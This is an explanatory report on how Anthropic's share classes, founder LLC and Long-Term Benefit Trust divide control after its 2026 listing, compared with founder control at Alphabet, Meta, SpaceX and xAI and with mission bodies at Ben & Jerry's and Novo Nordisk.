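Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and another $26 billion through a private placement, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The price closed that day at $97.17, which valued the shares then outstanding at about $1.27 trillion.

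Investors who bought ordinary stock in Anthropic's listing got almost no control over the company. Anthropic described the arrangement in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and later amended. It warned ordinary stockholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which stockholders vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The company's seven founders direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

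### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
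| T | The trust, which has the only share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of matters | None |

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

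New stock cannot dilute the Class F share's voting power. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, their holders together would still have 49.9% of the general vote.

Anthropic's largest business partners, including Amazon, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote in its elections. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, so the fund gives management no extra votes.

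Under Class E, one of the five share classes, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares he or she has pledged to charity, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These votes count only on special matters, but those include changes to the trust's power.

### Counting the votes

Any four founders can direct the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to win against all other votes combined. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders together own about 10% of the company. If their holdings were equal, four of them would own less than 6%.

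Each founder also holds Class A stock with about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders would therefore outvote the other three and every other stockholder combined, by roughly 56.5% to 43.5%. When all seven agree, they cast about 61% of the general vote.

If the trust's decisions require only a simple majority, three of the four trustees in office at the time of the filing could choose most of Anthropic's board.

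| Who acts | What they can do alone | What they cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any four founders | Elect three directors, decide stockholder proposals, and block a merger that needs stockholders' consent | Remove the trust's directors |
| Three trustees | Elect and remove four directors, subject to a special rule for one seat | Vote on mergers or stockholder proposals, set strategy or manage the company |

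Under Delaware law, some decisions, such as mergers, normally require the approval of the board and then of the stockholders, so the founders and the trust's directors could each block a merger that the other side wanted. The trust's four directors would have to vote together, however, because the other three directors need only one of them to make a majority.

The listing gave the founders control of a board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, says that outside investors holding voting preferred stock had until then elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The founders and Class A holders now fill that seat together, though in practice the founders decide. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, in The Straits Times, reported that the other two directors elected this way would be Dario and Daniela Amodei.

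That largely establishes that the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, by elimination, Chris Liddell. In early October the fourth seat was still empty, more than four months after Jay Kreps left.

If the trustees had wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive that month, their four directors could have dismissed him by 4 votes to 3 on a full board. With three directors on each side, the motion would have failed. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive could break ties on most other questions, provided he had no conflict of interest. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again for the listing, so this rule may have changed. But the trustees had let one vacancy cancel their majority, a surprising oversight just before the largest test of the structure so far.

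If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A votes. For example, if one founder left and the other six divided 3–3, a 60–40 vote among Class A holders would become a 60–40 result overall. Three dissenting founders could therefore leave the decision to the other stockholders. Departures can also concentrate power, since two founders could direct the 50.1% if only three remained.

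### Overruling the trust

The founders cannot dismiss the trust's directors with their ordinary 50.1%, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' Class E votes as covering "specified protections".

In Anthropic's September 2026 certificate, loops found no provision that let stockholders override the trust. This was a large change from earlier versions, which allowed an override by supermajorities of founders and investors. Stockholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops therefore inferred that any means of dissolving the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

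Jesse Fried had praised the old override because investors could use it to stop trustees who damaged the company. An override held by founders and employees protects investors only when the people who run Anthropic agree with them, and it protects the founders from the trustees who are supposed to oversee them.

The strength of the override depends on the majority it requires among Class E votes. A simple majority would make the trust fairly easy to override, because the founders are the voters' employers and nearly all of the voters presumably own Anthropic stock. A high supermajority would protect the trust better, but perhaps not enough in a crisis. At OpenAI in 2023, about 97% of the staff signed the letter that helped to restore Altman, a share that would clear almost any threshold. The Class E vote would give Anthropic's employees a legal means of doing what OpenAI's employees did by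 threatening to leave.

The comparison has limits, because a vote on the trust's powers need not threaten employees with losing their colleagues or a chance to sell shares. Anthropic's system also gives the most weight to employees who have pledged the most stock to charity, and they may care more about the company's mission than the average employee does. They might side with the trustees, and then the founders could not overrule the trust. But a higher share price increases the value of what these employees plan to give away, so they still have a reason to care about profit.

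A special rule also applies to one of the four seats that the trust elects, which Mowshowitz calls "trickier" than the others. The trust's majority on the seven-member board depends on that seat. If anyone else can block or influence the trust's choice for it, the trust can freely choose only three directors, and neither the trust nor the founders would control the board without the director in that seat.

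Formally, the trust is stronger in ordinary business because a majority of the board, but not of stockholders, can dismiss the chief executive. The founders are stronger if they can count on the employees' support. Which of the two is stronger overall depends on the majority needed for an override and on who can influence the fourth seat. The founders also have the advantage of running the company, and the trustees rely on them for much of their information about it.

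### When founder control ends

Class F has no fixed end date, but the share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The Straits Times refers to "co-founders or their successors", which suggests that the arrangement could outlast some of the founders.

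According to Lichtenberg, a founder can donate 98% of his or her stock and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven founders did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still direct 50.1% of the general vote.

When Class F ends, Class E ends too, and Class A holders gain control of the general vote. They could not use that control quickly because, according to KSL, the board would have three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms. Most large American companies have abandoned staggered terms and elect every director annually so that stockholders can react faster to bad decisions.

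The trust would still elect most of the board because Class T has no expiry date, so staggered terms would add little protection against a takeover unless the trust had also lost its share. Anthropic has planned for that loss. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

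The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave, particularly if the employees' part in the override lapses with Class E. Mowshowitz expects this to come too late to matter much, because he thinks founder control will last until well past when Anthropic expects the singularity, when AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. If he is right, the founders will still be in charge when Anthropic makes the decisions that most worried the trust's designers.

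### The controlled-company exemption and the board's committees

Nasdaq treats a listed company as "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for executive pay and board nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

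Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. This is rather awkward because the trust exists to provide independent oversight, yet it is the legal reason an executive can sit on a committee that other companies must keep independent.

The practical harm is probably smaller than it looks. The trust elects its four directors whatever the committee recommends, and the founders would control the other three seats even if outsiders ran the committee. But nominating committees often advise on who should serve on a board's other committees, which at Anthropic could include the one responsible for safety.

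The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is a founder or an Anthropic executive, and the trust apparently elected both. This gives the trustees a more direct route to safety decisions than they had when they relied on the whole board. But a committee of two has no majority if its members disagree, and if one is absent, it depends on a single person who also has another job or other commitments.

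The committee also belongs to Anthropic's board, whereas OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation and has a chair who cannot be a director of the company. A board can usually change the membership and duties of its own committees. Four directors could therefore weaken Anthropic's committee, and the three the founders elect would need only one more vote to do so.

Independence from the share price was a central part of the trust's design, and trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. But the directors they elect, who vote on the board, can have one. Hastings has 9,410 shares, worth about $900,000 at the first day's closing price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering, according to Financial Express. He is a billionaire, so his personal holding is unlikely to influence him much. The prospectus also disclosed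 a proposed $3 million purchase connected with Liddell.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic believes that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It argues that they have put safety before revenue, for example by restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. The company also chose not to build image and video generators, which would have used computing power it wanted for research and safety. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised, "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", as The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported.

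These examples are reasonable evidence of the founders' intentions, but Anthropic made both choices before it had a Class F share. Defenders of Class F can answer that Anthropic was then a private company whose biggest investors had no votes. A listing would have exposed it to activist investors and, at least in principle, to a hostile takeover. Anthropic has long worried about authoritarians gaining control of powerful AI, and the new structure makes an unwanted merger or tender offer much harder.

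Another point in its favour is that no single founder has control. Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three of the other founders to direct the Class F share, whereas some technology companies give one person control. The seven founders have worked together since they left OpenAI, and two of them are siblings. Their unity makes the arrangement stable, but it also makes four of them less likely to vote against the chief executive.

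Investors mainly complain that they carry the financial risk without a corresponding vote. Anthropic admits in the prospectus that its decisions may conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", and asks them not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms". Protos objects that public stockholders must trust that the founders are fit to lead, since they can never vote the founders out.

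Large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, with little success. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies with two or more classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The founders of the most sought-after companies are the ones who can insist on control, so this difference does not show that founder control improves returns. Investors accepted founder control at Anthropic, where orders reached about six times the number of shares on offer.

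People who wanted a stronger trust have a more serious objection, which is that the founders run the company, elect three of its directors and may be able to overrule the body that elects the other four. Mowshowitz adds that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also thinks Anthropic's prospectus downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that Anthropic will slow the development of advanced models only if the rest of the industry does too. If so, it is less clear why the founders need so much protection from investors.

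loops wants Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. The voting agreement could conceivably oblige the trust to elect particular directors. That is speculation, but the public should not have to speculate about who chooses the board of a company that warns of catastrophic risks from its own products.

The share classes also cannot protect Anthropic from commercial pressure that does not depend on votes. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 but helped reverse the board's decision. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic had about $230 billion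 in cash after the listing, so it could afford to delay a model for a long time. But with commitments this large, it needs its revenue to keep growing regardless of who elects its directors.

### The founders' pledges

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to charitable causes. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price, so the seven pledges total roughly $130 billion. Each founder also planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million at $83 a share.

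Dario Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares that he no longer owns, because he holds irrevocable proxies over them. The shares belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. They carry little voting power compared with the Class F share, but both arrangements separate the founders' control from their wealth.

That separation has some merit. A founder who expects to give away most of a fortune has less to gain personally from releasing a risky model, and can make the gift without handing control to investors. But each founder's remaining 20% would be worth about $4.7 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce that by nearly $500 million. The charities would lose four times as much, which could weigh heavily on a founder who believes the money will save lives.

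## Google, Meta and SpaceX: AI labs under founder control

Anthropic's founders can win most stockholder votes, but a trust elects the majority of the company's board. Google, Meta and SpaceX also develop advanced AI, but their founders have no such body to deal with. If a foundation or trust changes how an AI company behaves, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from these three.

### Who holds the votes

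| Company | Founder | Share of the vote | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Larry Page | 27.4% | April 2026 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Sergey Brin | 25.3% | April 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60.8% | April 2026 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82.4% | Just after its 2026 listing |

All three companies give their founders Class B shares with ten votes each. Page and Brin together have 52.7% of the vote at Alphabet, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), though their voting shares make up only about 6% of the company's stock. Zuckerberg has 3.42 billion votes, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, out of roughly 5.62 billion attached to the shares listed in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Musk's figure is the forecast in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Motley Fool's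 *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) puts his share of the vote above 85%, apparently because it includes stock options and restricted stock.

Page and Brin have the least control of the four. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other stockholders could decide the vote. Their Class B shares turn into ordinary Class A shares when they sell them. Issuing new stock also dilutes their voting power, though only slightly so far. After a share offering in June 2026, all Class B shares together still had 58.8% of the vote, according to Alphabet (2026).

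Musk's position is much harder to challenge. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that Class B holders alone elect a majority of SpaceX's board, and that only they can remove him as chief executive or chairman. In practice, he could not be removed from either role without his own vote. Fortune (2026) reported that the charter also lets him run businesses that compete directly with SpaceX.

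Musk defends this control as a way to "focus on long term", meaning five to ten years. In an interview with The Economist, quoted by Webull, he said that quarterly results put public companies under constant pressure. This is a reasonable argument, and it also applies to safety, because investors could not vote out Musk or Zuckerberg for holding back a profitable but dangerous model for a year. Anthropic makes a similar case for its founders' Class F share. But at Meta and SpaceX, nobody has the job of pressing the founder to be careful, and the founder has a fortune in the company's stock.

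### What Alphabet's other stockholders voted for

Founder control matters more for safety if outside investors care about safety. Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026 offers some evidence that they do, because four of the ten stockholder proposals explicitly concerned AI. All ten proposals failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company sec-api.io, estimates how the votes would have gone without the Class B shares.

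| Proposal | Support as voted | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The estimates assume that every Class B share voted with the board. If some did not, outside support was lower still.

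Almost all of Alphabet's outside stockholders want equal votes, but most of them would not have used those votes to demand more oversight of AI. Some may have thought the board had already addressed the issue. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal on the audit committee. The new committee met once that year. Alphabet had also just earned $132 billion in profit, which probably made investors less inclined to interfere.

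### Meta and child safety

The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed to a very large settlement in August 2026 after resisting shareholder activists on child safety for years. Some investors blamed the voting structure. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a proposal for one vote per share, which listed "damages to child mental health" among the controversies at Meta, where the chief executive controls the majority of votes.

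At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal on child safety and executive pay won 3.4% of the vote, and one for equal voting rights won 26.5%. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against both, at least two-thirds of the other votes favoured equal rights, but only about a tenth favoured the child-safety proposal, which would have failed even without his votes. Some investors may worry about child safety but dislike changes to pay formulas, so this result is weak evidence of how they would have voted on a simpler proposal or in earlier years.

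State governments succeeded where the activists had failed. In 2023, 29 state attorneys general sued Meta, accusing it of misleading the public about the risks Facebook and Instagram pose to young people. More states joined later, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California. Meta settled in the second week of the trial.

The company put the cost at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion would go to the states and $5.3 billion depended on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps, according to Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci (2026), in *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives a maximum of $17 billion over ten years. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to:

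- limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default;
- block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block;
- stop displaying the number of "likes" on minors' posts;
- hire an independent auditor who can speak to the attorneys general.

The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

Zuckerberg's voting control protected him from his investors but not from the states or Meta's competitors. Under the settlement, the two-hour limit falls to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt similar measures. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said success depended on "all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". Even a founder who cannot be voted out may refuse to be more careful than competitors, for fear of losing customers to them.

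Outvoted stockholders can also sue. In an earlier case over Facebook users' privacy, they accused Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders of failing to supervise the company and sought $8 billion. The defendants settled for $190 million, and the board agreed to new rules on directors' conduct and whistleblowers, according to Al Bayan's *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية*. Insurance paid the settlement, which probably did little to deter someone as wealthy as Zuckerberg. The former Meta directors due to testify included Reed Hastings, whom Anthropic's trust has appointed to Anthropic's board.

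### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google once came close to having something like its own mission body. It bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their proposals included a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

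Google called off the talks in spring 2021. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of their work instead. Google's exact reasons are less clear than its interests. DeepMind had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year at Google's expense, and AI was becoming central to Google's products. If DeepMind had become independent, Google would have kept paying for it with much less say over the results.

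DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power after selling the company to Google. They could have resigned, and their researchers might have followed, but they had no vote or contract that could force Google to give up control. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety group, lists the combined unit's legal structure as part of Google, "a public for-profit company".

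### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies suggesting that AI was too dangerous to develop purely for profit. According to Gizmodo, stockholders could sue to hold xAI to its public purpose through a "benefit enforcement proceeding". This was a weak safeguard because xAI was a young private company whose investors had strong reason to stay on good terms with Musk.

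CNBC, citing Nevada records, reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status by May 2024. Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission only a few months before the change. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had not taken charitable donations, but it dropped its commitment to a public purpose while Musk was asking a court to enforce OpenAI's.

xAI bought Musk's social media company X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's prospectus treats both as deals between companies "under common control", because Musk controlled them all. The Motley Fool judged the second a great deal for xAI that significantly diluted SpaceX's existing stockholders. xAI's technology now belongs to a Texas company in which Musk has more than four-fifths of the vote.

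### Does legal structure change what companies do?

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada. She asks whether the companies' different legal structures affect their conduct. Google is an ordinary for-profit company with no body responsible for upholding a mission, so she can compare it with the other two. OpenAI has changed its structure twice, so she can also compare its conduct before and after those changes. She then considers ways to enforce the companies' missions.

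She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their structure, because advanced AI costs so much that every developer has to keep attracting investors. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Other observers have reached similar views. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Law Review survey, suggests that OpenAI may have drifted substantially from its original commitments despite its novel structure. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* goes further, calling OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite" since 2019 because it depended on Microsoft's money. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned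 that neither company was acting responsibly. The histories of DeepMind and xAI also fit these views. DeepMind's owner refused to create an independent structure, and xAI's founder discarded the company's existing public purpose.

Three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal structure from the effects of their other differences. Google has a very profitable search business, while OpenAI and Anthropic need outside money. Anthropic's founders chose an unusual structure because they already worried about safety, so they might have behaved the same way in an ordinary company. Comparing OpenAI before and after it changed its structure avoids some of these problems, but OpenAI made the change to raise money, so commercial pressure may have caused both the new structure and the new conduct.

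Adding more companies to this comparison would be difficult. Idris, in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, counted only four nonprofits or benefit corporations among 96 American generative AI startups.

Lévesque's conclusion is also hard to disprove. Critics can accuse a company that delays a model of protecting its brand, and a company that releases one can reply that the revenue pays for safety research. If both count as following the market, the conclusion is true of any company that survives. A fairer test is whether a company gave up money that a competitor in the same position would have taken.

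### The best counterexamples

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes closest to passing that test. The company refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, which set it against one of the world's largest customers, whereas OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the year before (Mukunda, in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*). Anthropic's refusal did not cover all military work, since the US reportedly used its systems in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker candidate because it came so soon after the Hugging Face break-in.

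These cases are evidence against the claim that AI companies always put money first, but they are much weaker evidence that a trust or foundation is the reason some don't. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's trustees or the directors they elected had any part in the Pentagon decision, and the same founders might have refused without them. Zuckerberg or Musk could also lawfully turn down such a contract.

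OpenAI's restructuring provides better evidence for the effect of structure. Two attorneys general had a say only because a charity controlled the company, and the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board. Investors still got most of what they wanted, including an end to the profit caps. The new terms may not last. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to modify them if they hurt the price of its listing. OpenAI would still have to ask, whereas Google needed no official's permission to end its talks with DeepMind.

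## Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk: mission bodies in other companies

The mission bodies at AI companies are only a few years old, but Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk have had theirs for much longer. Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, gained an independent board in 2000, and by early 2026 none of its independent directors remained. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and replaced most of the company's board in 2025.

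### The contract with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and gave it a reputation for progressive politics. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to give a board of independent directors lasting authority over Ben & Jerry's social mission. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock", according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

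The board had 11 seats, nine of them for independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the other two directors, one of whom was the chief executive. It promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Fried and Reiter describe how the contract divided the other powers:

| Matter | Independent board | Unilever |
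|---|---|---|
| Social mission | Primary responsibility | Had to let the board do its job |
| Brand | Could block the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and trademark licences | Ran the business day to day |
| Charity | Decided who received the annual donations | Supplied the money |
| Chief executive | Had a right to be consulted | Made the appointment |
| Finance and operations | None | Full control |
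| Stock | None | All of it |

For two decades, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by their account Unilever dropped the plan. They also resisted cheaper ingredients and at times considered suing Unilever.

### Ice cream in the West Bank

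An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it occupies. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to stop sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

The directors did not even control the announcement. The chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the board had not wanted. Although the board was responsible for the social mission, the people who ran the website worked for the chief executive, so the directors had to send their own statement to NBC News.

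Many American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six responded to the decision by ordering their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period, while Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever also published disappointing financial results at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall the boycott caused.

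Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against. Unilever replied, "The deal has already closed" (Fortune, 2022). The dispute ended with Zinger free to continue the sales in the settlements that the directors had set out to stop.

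It is debatable whether the contract allowed the board to take this position. The contract protected the company's "historical social mission", which Fried and Reiter say was about sustainability, charity and ingredients, and which they note the company's articles call "nonpartisan". The former directors answer that Ben & Jerry's campaigned on Cold War spending, the Gulf War and LGBTQ+ rights before Unilever bought it. The contract let the mission evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history, so each side can find support in it. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, so he is not completely detached.

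### How the independent directors lost their seats

Unilever and the board settled their lawsuit in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

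In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking public statements, including a call for a ceasefire in Gaza. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. It had a good defense to part of the claim about money, because an arbitrator had already found that it acted reasonably when it rejected Mittal's first choice of charities.

The directors also say that a Unilever executive told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to dismiss him. In March 2025 Unilever told the directors it would replace Stever and gave them four days to respond. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). To carry out its wishes, the board relied on a chief executive whose job depended on Unilever.

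Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Within days Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to bar independent directors who had served more than nine years, counting years served before the change. This disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had left and that the other two had ties to Magnum and Unilever.

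Ben & Jerry's said the changes would strengthen the board's governance and that the code of conduct was consistent with the 2000 contract. The former directors point out that the contract sets no limit on how long they can serve. They argue that disqualifying a director amounts to removing one, which Magnum could not do without a written request from the majority. This argument is strong on the wording they quote, but no court has ruled on it.

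In August 2026 a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, could sue on the company's behalf. He ruled that the contract lists all the board's powers and "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). He acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the contract gave the board. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments for themselves.

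Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, found through an executive search firm. All three have backgrounds in social justice or civil rights. According to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*, Cohen says Magnum had no authority to appoint them, while a company spokeswoman says Magnum was not involved. The contract gave the choice to the existing independent directors, but none remained. Wells-Spackman's (2026) *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* reported that the company also signalled it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation entirely.

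In September 2026 a spokesperson told Food Processing that Ben & Jerry's had recently taken positions on immigration enforcement and voting rights and had criticised the Trump administration over mail-in voting (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). This is evidence against Cohen's claim that Magnum has silenced the company. But the independent board existed to let Ben & Jerry's take positions its owner disliked, and it is not clear that the new directors could let it do that.

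### The power the board lacked

The independent directors had no reliable way to enforce the contract. It entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke its promises, but Ben & Jerry's would have to sue its own parent, which held all its stock and chose its chief executive. The directors assumed they could sue on the company's behalf and did so in 2022, but the case settled before a judge had decided whether they could.

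A clear right to sue would have helped, though probably not enough. Unilever had already completed its deal with Zinger when the directors sued in 2022, and the former directors were still in court eight months after losing their seats. Voting stock would have protected them much better. If the independent board had held a special share that required its consent to bylaw changes, the directors could have blocked Magnum's changes. OpenAI's Foundation has Class N stock with protections of this kind, and Anthropic's trust has its Class T share.

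### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its stake in Novo Nordisk through an investment company, Novo Holdings. Novo Nordisk has two share classes. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, each of which carries ten times as many votes as a B share. The B shares trade on the stock market.

In 2025, about 24 of every 100 Novo Nordisk shares were A shares and 76 were B shares. The Foundation held all 24 A shares and about 4 of the B shares:

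| Holder | Shares | Votes | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation | 24 A and 4 B | 240 + 4 = 244 | 28% | 77% |
| Everyone else | 72 B | 72 | 72% | 23% |

The Foundation's articles do not allow it to sell the A shares, so a bidder who bought every other share would still have less than a quarter of the votes. The Foundation can choose all the directors whom stockholders elect. Danish law lets employees elect half as many directors as stockholders do, so in 2025 Novo Nordisk had four directors elected by employees and eight elected by stockholders.

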